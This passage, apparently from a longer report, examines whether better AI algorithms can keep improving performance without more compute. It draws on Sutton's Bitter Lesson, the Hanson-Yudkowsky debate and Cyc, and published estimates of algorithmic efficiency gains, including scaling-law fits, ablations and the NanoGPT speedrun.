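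This history counts against the third part of the strong claim, that no more compute is necessary. But it's weaker evidence than it looks, because all four successes happened while computation was getting cheaper, so they don't show what would have happened if it hadn't. The strong claim assumes that computation stays constant, and Sutton says that in that case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve.

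In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton praises search and learning, which are themselves algorithms, because they keep improving as computation grows. He doesn't say that algorithms don't matter and scale is enough, though people sometimes read him that way. Researchers also had to invent self-play and the neural networks that replaced hand-written vision programs. A new learning algorithm that got ten times as much from each chip would be consistent with his lesson.

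Sutton rejects the idea that researchers should work out a neat encoding of human knowledge and install it. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and he wants AI "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." His history is a serious warning against trying to encode knowledge better by designing the encoding by hand, but his lesson doesn't rule out a program that learns the encoding from text.

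Language models are an awkward example for Sutton because they use huge amounts of both computation and human knowledge. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that readers have overlooked the human knowledge. Sutton warned against putting researchers' own knowledge into a system's design. He said little about the knowledge that enters through the training data, and people are the only source of good language data.

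On this view, games are a poor guide to language. A program can play any number of games of Go, choose which positions to study and get equally reliable information from each. But someone has to write a text before a program can learn from it, and the text's quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers also compares today's developers, who choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, to the engineers who once wrote hundreds of rules by hand. In her comparison, hundreds of examples have replaced each rule.

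This works well up to a point because a few words and patterns in language are very common, so almost any large sample covers them. Many others are rare, and most samples miss them. Developers can't easily tell which rare patterns are missing. According to Rogers's slides for a 2026 conference, synthetic text doesn't solve this problem, because a model can write more examples of what a summary looks like but can't supply the facts in it.

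Rogers denies that existing data can be enough. This is surely right for subjects that people create and keep changing, such as laws, customs and slang. No algorithm can work out next year's tax rules from this year's texts. The objection is much less persuasive for mathematics and programming, where a checker can confirm that a proof or program is correct even if no person wrote it.

### A few deep ideas or a mass of detail

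In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Much of their disagreement was about what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could make an enormous difference, while Hanson expected intelligence to consist of a great mass of useful detail.

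Hanson's best example is the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key ideas were enough, the team should have advanced much faster than the rest of the world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

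Hanson later compared a mind to a city. New York is valuable because of how its people and businesses fit together, and nobody has a theory that would let them design a better city from scratch. Cities improve as people get lots of details right, and Hanson expected the same of minds. He was denying that any single algorithm could turn recorded knowledge into general ability.

Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA and have brains with a similar broad layout, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A fairly small difference in design seems to decide whether an animal can learn all of human culture or none of it. He also thought it much better for an AI to generate specific facts from general principles than to be told them one by one.

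The chimpanzee argument shows that design can be necessary, but not that it matters most, since a human child who never met another person wouldn't know about Paris either.

### Cyc

Hanson's favourite illustration was Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Lenat had previously built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Before a program can learn much from an encyclopaedia, it needs to know things that encyclopaedias leave out, such as that people stay dead once they die.

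The plan was to enter such facts in a formal logical language until the system had enough of them to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI. They changed Cyc's program only when it couldn't accommodate some piece of knowledge.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000 person-years and contained around 24.5 million rules and assertions. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never took over its own learning as Lenat had planned. In 2008 Hanson called its knowledge base spectacular and expected serious AI projects to import it if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. Instead, language models learned a good deal of common sense from ordinary text.

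Yudkowsky was scathing about Cyc at the time. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of letters. A chess computer would play just as well afterwards, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing, because English-speaking readers were supplying the meaning of the names themselves. Hanson replied that scrambling every word a person heard or spoke would ruin that person's conversation as well.

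Language models make this test look less decisive than Yudkowsky thought. A model receives every token as an arbitrary number, and it would learn just as much if someone renumbered the whole vocabulary before training. It can still learn a lot from how words occur together, given enough text and a procedure for learning from it. So the lack of built-in meaning in Cyc's symbols was not its fatal problem.

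Cyc had neither on a similar scale. If the average assertion takes ten words, Cyc's 24.5 million assertions come to about 245 million words, slightly more than Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by the age of 18. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a childhood's worth of content isn't enough without a good way of learning from it, and that people can't write down most of what they know at a reasonable cost.

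Neither conclusion counts against an encoding that a program learns, such as the parameters of a language model, which work far better than Cyc did. Cyc is evidence against relying on knowledge engineers to write the encoding, more than against the strong claim about algorithms.

People still disagree about who won the debate. Yudkowsky says that Hanson's view ruled out a system like GPT-3, which learned many skills from one general training process. According to Longterm Wiki, a LessWrong analysis of the two men's predictions gave Hanson a slight edge. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong retrospective, objected that Hanson's model implied deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own engineering.

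Yudkowsky and Lenat each seem to have been partly right. One fairly simple learning method turned out to cover law, chemistry and programming, much as Yudkowsky would have hoped. But it became impressive only after developers trained it on trillions of tokens, so Lenat had a point about the need for content, even though he chose a hopeless way to collect it. The strong claim requires the simple method to work without ever more content, and the debate doesn't settle whether that is possible.

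### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to seven questions:

1. How fast have better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance?
2. Do those savings still appear when nobody has more compute to spend?
3. How much of the measured progress came from better data, as Morris and Patel suspect?
4. How much more could a model learn from text that developers already have?
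5. How compactly can a model store what it learns?
6. Can an AI work out new knowledge from existing knowledge, or does it need new observations?
7. How much of what people know has nobody ever written down?

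## How fast algorithms have reduced the compute needed

Published estimates suggest that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year. Where the true rate falls in that range matters a great deal for the strong claim. At a factor of 3 a year, a developer who bought no more chips would have the equivalent of 27 times as much compute after three years. At a factor of 10, the developer would have the equivalent of 1,000 times as much.

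For most of these estimates, researchers measure how much AI systems improved, subtract what the growth in compute should have contributed, and credit the rest to "algorithmic progress". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. "Algorithmic progress" in these estimates therefore includes better algorithms, better training data and anything else besides compute that improved the systems.

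### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure the reduction is to choose a fixed score on a test and list the models that have reached it. The researcher keeps only the models that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed has fallen.

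Suppose four models reach the chosen score:

| Months after the first | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm (base 10) | Used for the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 25.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 × 10^24 | 24.5 | Yes |
| 8 | 5 × 10^24 | 24.7 | No, an earlier model was cheaper |
| 12 | 10^24 | 24.0 | Yes |

The best-fit line through the three remaining points falls by 1.0 a year, so the compute needed falls tenfold each year, or by half every 3.6 months. But developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so the figures are usually outsiders' guesses. If the last model used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the figure assumed here, the line falls by 1.3 a year and the estimated reduction doubles to twentyfold a year.

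Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress directly by rebuilding and training image classifiers. They found that matching AlexNet's 2012 performance took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, much slower than most recent estimates for language models.

The choice of target score also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this choice could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by around a factor of ten. An old method can reach an easy score with a little more compute than a newer one, so the newer method seems to save little. The old method might need vastly more compute to reach a hard score.

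Trends estimated from very few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

### Adding time to a scaling law

The other method uses all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow with time:

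N_eff = N × 2^(t/T_N) and D_eff = D × 2^(t/T_D)

Here t is the time since some starting date, T_N is the time better methods take to double the value of each parameter, and T_D is the time they take to double the value of each token. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If T_N and T_D were both 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

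The team fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. It tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose the one that best predicted models left out of the fit. The team estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

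This estimate became the standard figure, though it covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. Epoch AI's summary credits the Transformer with nearly two years' worth of progress and the Chinchilla scaling rule with 8 to 16 months' worth. It attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data, and the other 5–40% to algorithms. Compute and algorithms improved together over the period, so the fit doesn't separate their effects well. Ho later recalculated the interval with updated data, and it widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

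### Newer and higher estimates

Loss on old text collections doesn't capture much of what people now want from AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Few of the models had scores on the same tests, so the paper estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty on a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

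The next step was to work out how much capability compute buys, using

C = k × log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences between them show the effect of compute alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, the software term b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

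That division makes the answer very sensitive to k. If more compute adds little capability, software has to explain more of the improvement. Estimating k separately from each of the first two Llama families gave rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the team couldn't explain the difference. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. This method is also biased, because newer models had both more compute and better methods, so it attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods.

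Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, returned to drawing lines in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used models from 2023 to 2025 and a published index that averages ten tests. He drew a separate line for each of twelve scores, which gave these rates:

| Score on the index | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line |
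|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 times | 7 |
| 10 | 70 times | 3 |
| 15 | 11 times | 6 |
| 20 | 9 times | 8 |
| 25 | 210 times | 7 |
| 30 | 17 times | 5 |
| 35 | 26 times | 5 |
| 40 | 17 times | 6 |
| 45 | 30,000 times | 6 |
| 50 | 2 times | 2 |
| 55 | 11 times | 2 |
| 60 | 6 times | 2 |

The median slope is 16 times a year. Scher's figure of 60 is an average of the slopes, with weights that he chose. The line for a score of 45 covers less than seven months, but leaving it out would lower that average to about 25 times a year.

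Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, criticised the method in the comments on the full LessWrong post. He thought that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. When Scher removed them, his weighted estimate was 44 times and the median was still 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought that the enormous spread showed the method to be unreliable, and that the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. But when he forecast how much less compute it would take after a year to match one recent DeepSeek model, his central guess implied a 12.7-fold reduction. Scher himself expected 20 times a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

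In February 2026 Epoch AI's Anson Ho reviewed these studies. His best guess was that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought the savings probably amounted to several times a year, because different approaches kept giving estimates of that size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored much better on the MMLU exam questions. This simple comparison gives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year, which is lower than Ho's best guess.

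Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

### Catching up, getting there first and using the result

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures how much the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after someone has first reached it, while the strong claim is mainly about reaching new levels.

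A developer catching up to the leader can train on the leader's answers, often knows roughly which method worked, and at least knows that success is possible. So if a model matches last year's best system with a twentieth of the compute, using the same method with 20 times as much compute might not improve on the best current system by as much as that saving suggests. Training-compute figures also usually leave out the compute used to train any larger model the developer relied on.

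Catch-up rates could also understate the value of progress at the frontier, according to Scher. If extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns there, a better method might produce gains that no affordable increase in compute could. He doubts the effect is large for practical tasks.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training, while the newer ones include some of it. Developers publish so little about their post-training compute that nobody can reliably estimate how it has changed over time.

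The price of using a model is a separate measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate the cost of running whole tests, because some newer models cost less per token but produce far more tokens. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate technical progress from price competition, the paper then considered only models that anyone can download and run. Among these, the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year after adjusting for the falling cost of hardware.

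The rate of reduction ranged from 1.7 times a year for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 31 times a year for the highest. These savings don't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training, because they can come from training small models on extra text or from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
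|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | 6 | 1–50 across model families |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training compute to catch up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (80% interval for Scher's forecast) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) |
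| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of use, without hardware or competition | about 3 | 1.7–31 by score, before those adjustments |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the last of these estimates more precisely as 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It treats this figure's similarity to the 2.7 for pre-training as agreement and combines the two with other estimates. But reducing the compute needed to train a model is different from making a smaller model that needs less compute to run, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

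### Whitfill's criticism

The time-based formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. This is false, since a leading company in 2023 knew techniques that most university groups didn't. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that these differences can make the estimates too high or too low.

If the developers with the most money also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The formula accounts for their extra parameters and data but not their better methods, so it attributes the whole gain to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a developer with better methods instead needs less data to stay ahead and doesn't scale up, scale looks less useful than it is. The formula then attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimates algorithmic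 progress.

Whitfill tested this with simulated results, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and setting true progress at 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much methods vary between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

He also found a hint that the real estimate is too high. When researchers vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed, the exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues had estimated about 0.04 from released models, and they divide by this exponent to get their yearly growth rate. Using 0.37 instead would make that rate about nine times smaller on a logarithmic scale, so 2.7 times a year would become about 1.12 times. Ho called this criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

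But the ninefold correction is probably much too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons. One is that the main 2024 fit left out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. A formula without this floor needs a much smaller exponent to follow a flattening curve. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, doubling the data for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens would reduce its loss by about 4%. Without a floor, the same doubling would cut the data part of the loss by 23% with an exponent of 0.37, or by about 3% with an exponent of 0.04. The small exponent may therefore describe the same behaviour fairly well.

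The more general criticism still holds. Released models can't show how a 2018 method would have performed with 2025's compute and data. Whitfill recommends varying the method and the compute separately in experiments, which Gundlach and others later did on a small scale.

### Byrnes's breakdown

The high estimates also seem implausible because it is hard to name inventions that would account for them. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms had become 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of this, along with methods whose advantage grows with scale.

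Byrnes tried to add up the known inventions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He treats the Transformer with well-chosen settings, including the Chinchilla correction, as one very important idea. Beyond that, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year:

- Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a large model for each token, save perhaps 2 to 3 times.
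- Five smaller changes, including better ways to represent word order and adjust the learning rate, save less than 1.5 times between them.
- He allows another factor of 2 for tricks that the published experiments didn't cover.

The upper figures multiply to 9. Byrnes puts the remaining improvements in four other groups. Some methods let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. Engineers also make better use of particular chips, though no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Better data contributes a good deal. Methods such as training on human feedback give models new abilities, and he thinks it makes little sense to express these as compute savings.

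Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and several of his factors are guesses. His list is still a useful check on the yearly rates, because anyone who believes that core algorithms improved much faster should be able to name the inventions he missed.

He also checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. In early 2026 it matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after about three hours of training on eight GPUs, at a cost of $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, which Byrnes suggests might break down like this:

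| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 times |
| Better data | 8 times |
| Together | 600 times |

Only the total saving comes from measured costs, and Byrnes chose the individual factors so that they would multiply to it. By his estimates, everything except hardware cut costs by a factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year. The learning algorithms alone cut them by a factor of about 1.26 per year. These rates are for matching a very old and easy target, so they may be weak evidence about progress at the frontier. But they are much lower than the factor of 16 to 60 per year that Scher found for recent models.

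### Amodei's four times a year

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were reducing the compute needed by "maybe ~4x/year". He wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements that reduce it by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. His estimate deserves some weight because he can see unpublished methods, but he gave no data for it.

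Byrnes finds it hard to believe that algorithms have cut the compute needed fourfold every year. Over seven years, that would be a reduction of about 16,000-fold, far more than the inventions he can identify would explain. He suspects double-counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that the share of their capacity it uses has fallen from 60% to 40%, and then write better software to get back to 60%. It could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the software only preserves the benefit of the extra chips, which the compute figures already include.

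This could explain part of the difference, but Byrnes is probably too hard on Amodei. In the same passage, Amodei cites a rate of 1.68 times a year from 2020 and says it has "probably sped up significantly since". If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120 times. Amodei also says the older figure left out hardware and efficiency, so his 4 may include some of both.

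### Reasoning models and GPT-5

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are a recent example of a large gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using roughly 10 times as much pre-training compute.

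A single tenfold gain, spread over the two and a half years in Scher's data, multiplies the yearly rate of improvement by about 2.5. This may be one reason his estimate is higher than those for pre-training alone. Developers won't necessarily find another method as good every few years.

Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. A model that writes thousands of extra tokens before each answer needs more compute for every question, which comparisons of training compute leave out. The gain was also largest where answers are easy to check, so a tenfold reduction in compute on competition mathematics may not carry over to writing or legal work.

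OpenAI apparently used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Rosetta Stone scale, about as much as the best models usually gain in a year. So a developer can make substantial progress without a larger training run, at least once. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, which suggests that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute at the time, but not a way to do without more.

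### Magic's claimed tenfold gain

The most dramatic recent claim comes from Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) says that Magic's pre-training method is more than 10 times as efficient as those used for the leading open models. Magic says it matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $500,000.

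Magic measured loss per byte of text, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into different tokens. It claimed a compute saving over DeepSeek's model of 48 times on private code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic attributes the savings to tens of changes to the model design, training procedure and choice of data.

These are Magic's own results on its own tests, and it hasn't released the model. An outside firm, Fireworks, checked the rival models' scores but not Magic's. Magic also chose its training data to favour programming and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so the compute saving may be smaller for other subjects than for code.

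Part of the saving may also come from the choice of comparison model. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 675 for every parameter the model uses at a time. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a larger model trained on less text could reach the same loss with about a third of the compute. This estimate is rough because the formula describes simpler designs than DeepSeek's. Magic doesn't publish the size of its models or how much text it used, so it's impossible to tell how much of the fiftyfold saving comes from the choice of comparison model.

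Magic also reports that its method became 505 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, including a 24-fold gain since July. But the method started out 5.6 to 24 times less efficient than the open models in its comparison, so some of that progress was catching up. If outsiders confirm the rest, Magic will have found far larger compute savings than Byrnes's list allows for, although some of them would come from its use of selected data rather than from algorithms.

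## How far efficiency gains depend on having more compute

Most estimates of yearly efficiency gains assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If so, a developer with a fixed number of chips benefits from new methods as much as one who keeps buying more. But some methods save far more in large runs than in small ones. Part of the measured progress would then come from developers using more compute, and that part would stop for any developer whose compute stayed the same.

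### Removing inventions one at a time

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025). The MIT-led team trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then ran ablations, replacing its newer parts with older ones one at a time. They measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Compute saved compared with the older choice |
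|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| The AdamW procedure for adjusting parameters | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 times |

The savings from separate algorithmic changes don't multiply as most estimates assume. If they did, those changes and the switch from the LSTM, the main design before the Transformer, would have made the modern network 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9 times. For four changes made since 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55 times, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. These shortfalls suggest that parts work best with others from the same period. An older part might therefore do worse in a modern network than in its original one, which would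 exaggerate the value of the newer part.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is closer to the prediction.

Either way, the gains are small. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total is about 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. But the ablated networks were very weak. At the loss the team used for these comparisons, 5.3, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%. The team next tested whether the gains get larger as models improve.

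### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM keeps only a running summary of what it has read, stored in a fixed set of numbers. A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much weight to give each one. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predict tokens near the start of a passage about as well as Transformers do, but do worse on later ones.

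Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They took 1.9 as the part of the loss that no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the rest:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
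| Early Transformer, without four of the newer choices | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the changes since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly. To match an early Transformer trained with compute C, it needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage. In the experiments, which covered only a short range, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at 4.4.

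The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The leading models used far more compute (Chinchilla used about 45 times as much in 2022), so if the curves hold, the Transformer helped their developers even more.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

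The other change that matters more at scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

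For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the two rules give very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.9 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 10 billion | 210 billion | 20 |

Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's own experiments but diverge at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at this budget. They used the original Chinchilla constants; with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor falls to about 2.4. It's also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

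As with Gopher and Chinchilla, matching the older model's loss with less compute takes about three times as much text, so a developer who had already used all the available text couldn't save compute this way.

The switch to Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, the other scale-dependent change by 3.7, and mixture-of-experts designs and the smaller changes by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which attributes 88% of the total to the two scale-dependent changes and 72% to the switch to Transformers alone. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period was perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that chips would gain in a decade if their performance doubled every two years.

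### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

When a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model every year, a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, with 4.1 times as much compute each time, which was roughly the trend for notable models. An ordinary Transformer needs twice the compute to match this model at any scale, while an LSTM needs a larger multiple each year. The starting figure of 1,000 below is illustrative.

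| Year | Compute, relative to the first year | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 16.8 | 2,660 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 68.9 | 4,330 times | 2 times |

In this example, efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Nobody has invented anything since the first year, and if the developer had stopped adding compute, the advantage over the LSTM would have stayed at 1,000 times.

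This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the yearly rates to forecast what better algorithms could do without more chips. But it doesn't show that new algorithms can't help. Developers already have enormous budgets, so if someone found a design that scaled better than the Transformer, they could use most of its advantage immediately. Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that such inventions are possible in principle, but suspects they are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already.

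### How reliable the extrapolation is

The figure of 3,360 is rough. The largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate depends on the curves holding for another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times, even when the curves still fit the results at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper estimated a total above 20,000 for a compute budget about eight times as large, and the larger budget explains only part of that difference. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in every variation the team tried, so the split between large and small changes is more reliable than the total.

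The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The LSTM passed its error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of a passage. Better settings might narrow the gap, though longer passages could widen it again by giving the Transformer more text to use.

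Several other studies found that a network's design barely affects how fast it improves with scale, although one on speech found the same difference between LSTMs and Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues did. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on training data, whose effects may also depend on scale.

### Speedruns with fixed data and hardware

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to the conditions of the strong claim. Contestants race to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss, using a fixed dataset and eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026.

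Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates that the contest reflects efficiency gains of about 1.6x a year, almost all from doing fewer operations rather than using the chips better. He spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, because the contest started from a recipe much like GPT-2's. The contest itself took only two years, but contestants spent the early part mainly adding techniques others had already invented. From January 2025 they relied more on new ideas, and the training time fell by 57% in 15 months, or about a factor of 2 a year.

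The gains in the contest showed no strong dependence on scale. The improvements saved about as much for a model with 1.5 billion parameters as for the small one, if anything slightly less. So people can still find useful algorithms when the data, model size and hardware stay the same. But the contestants are reaching an old target more quickly, which is easier than reaching a new level of ability. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models.

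### Whether finding better algorithms takes compute

Even if a better algorithm needs no extra compute to run, researchers may need a lot of compute to find it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing each of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Yet about half of the 36 could have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips.

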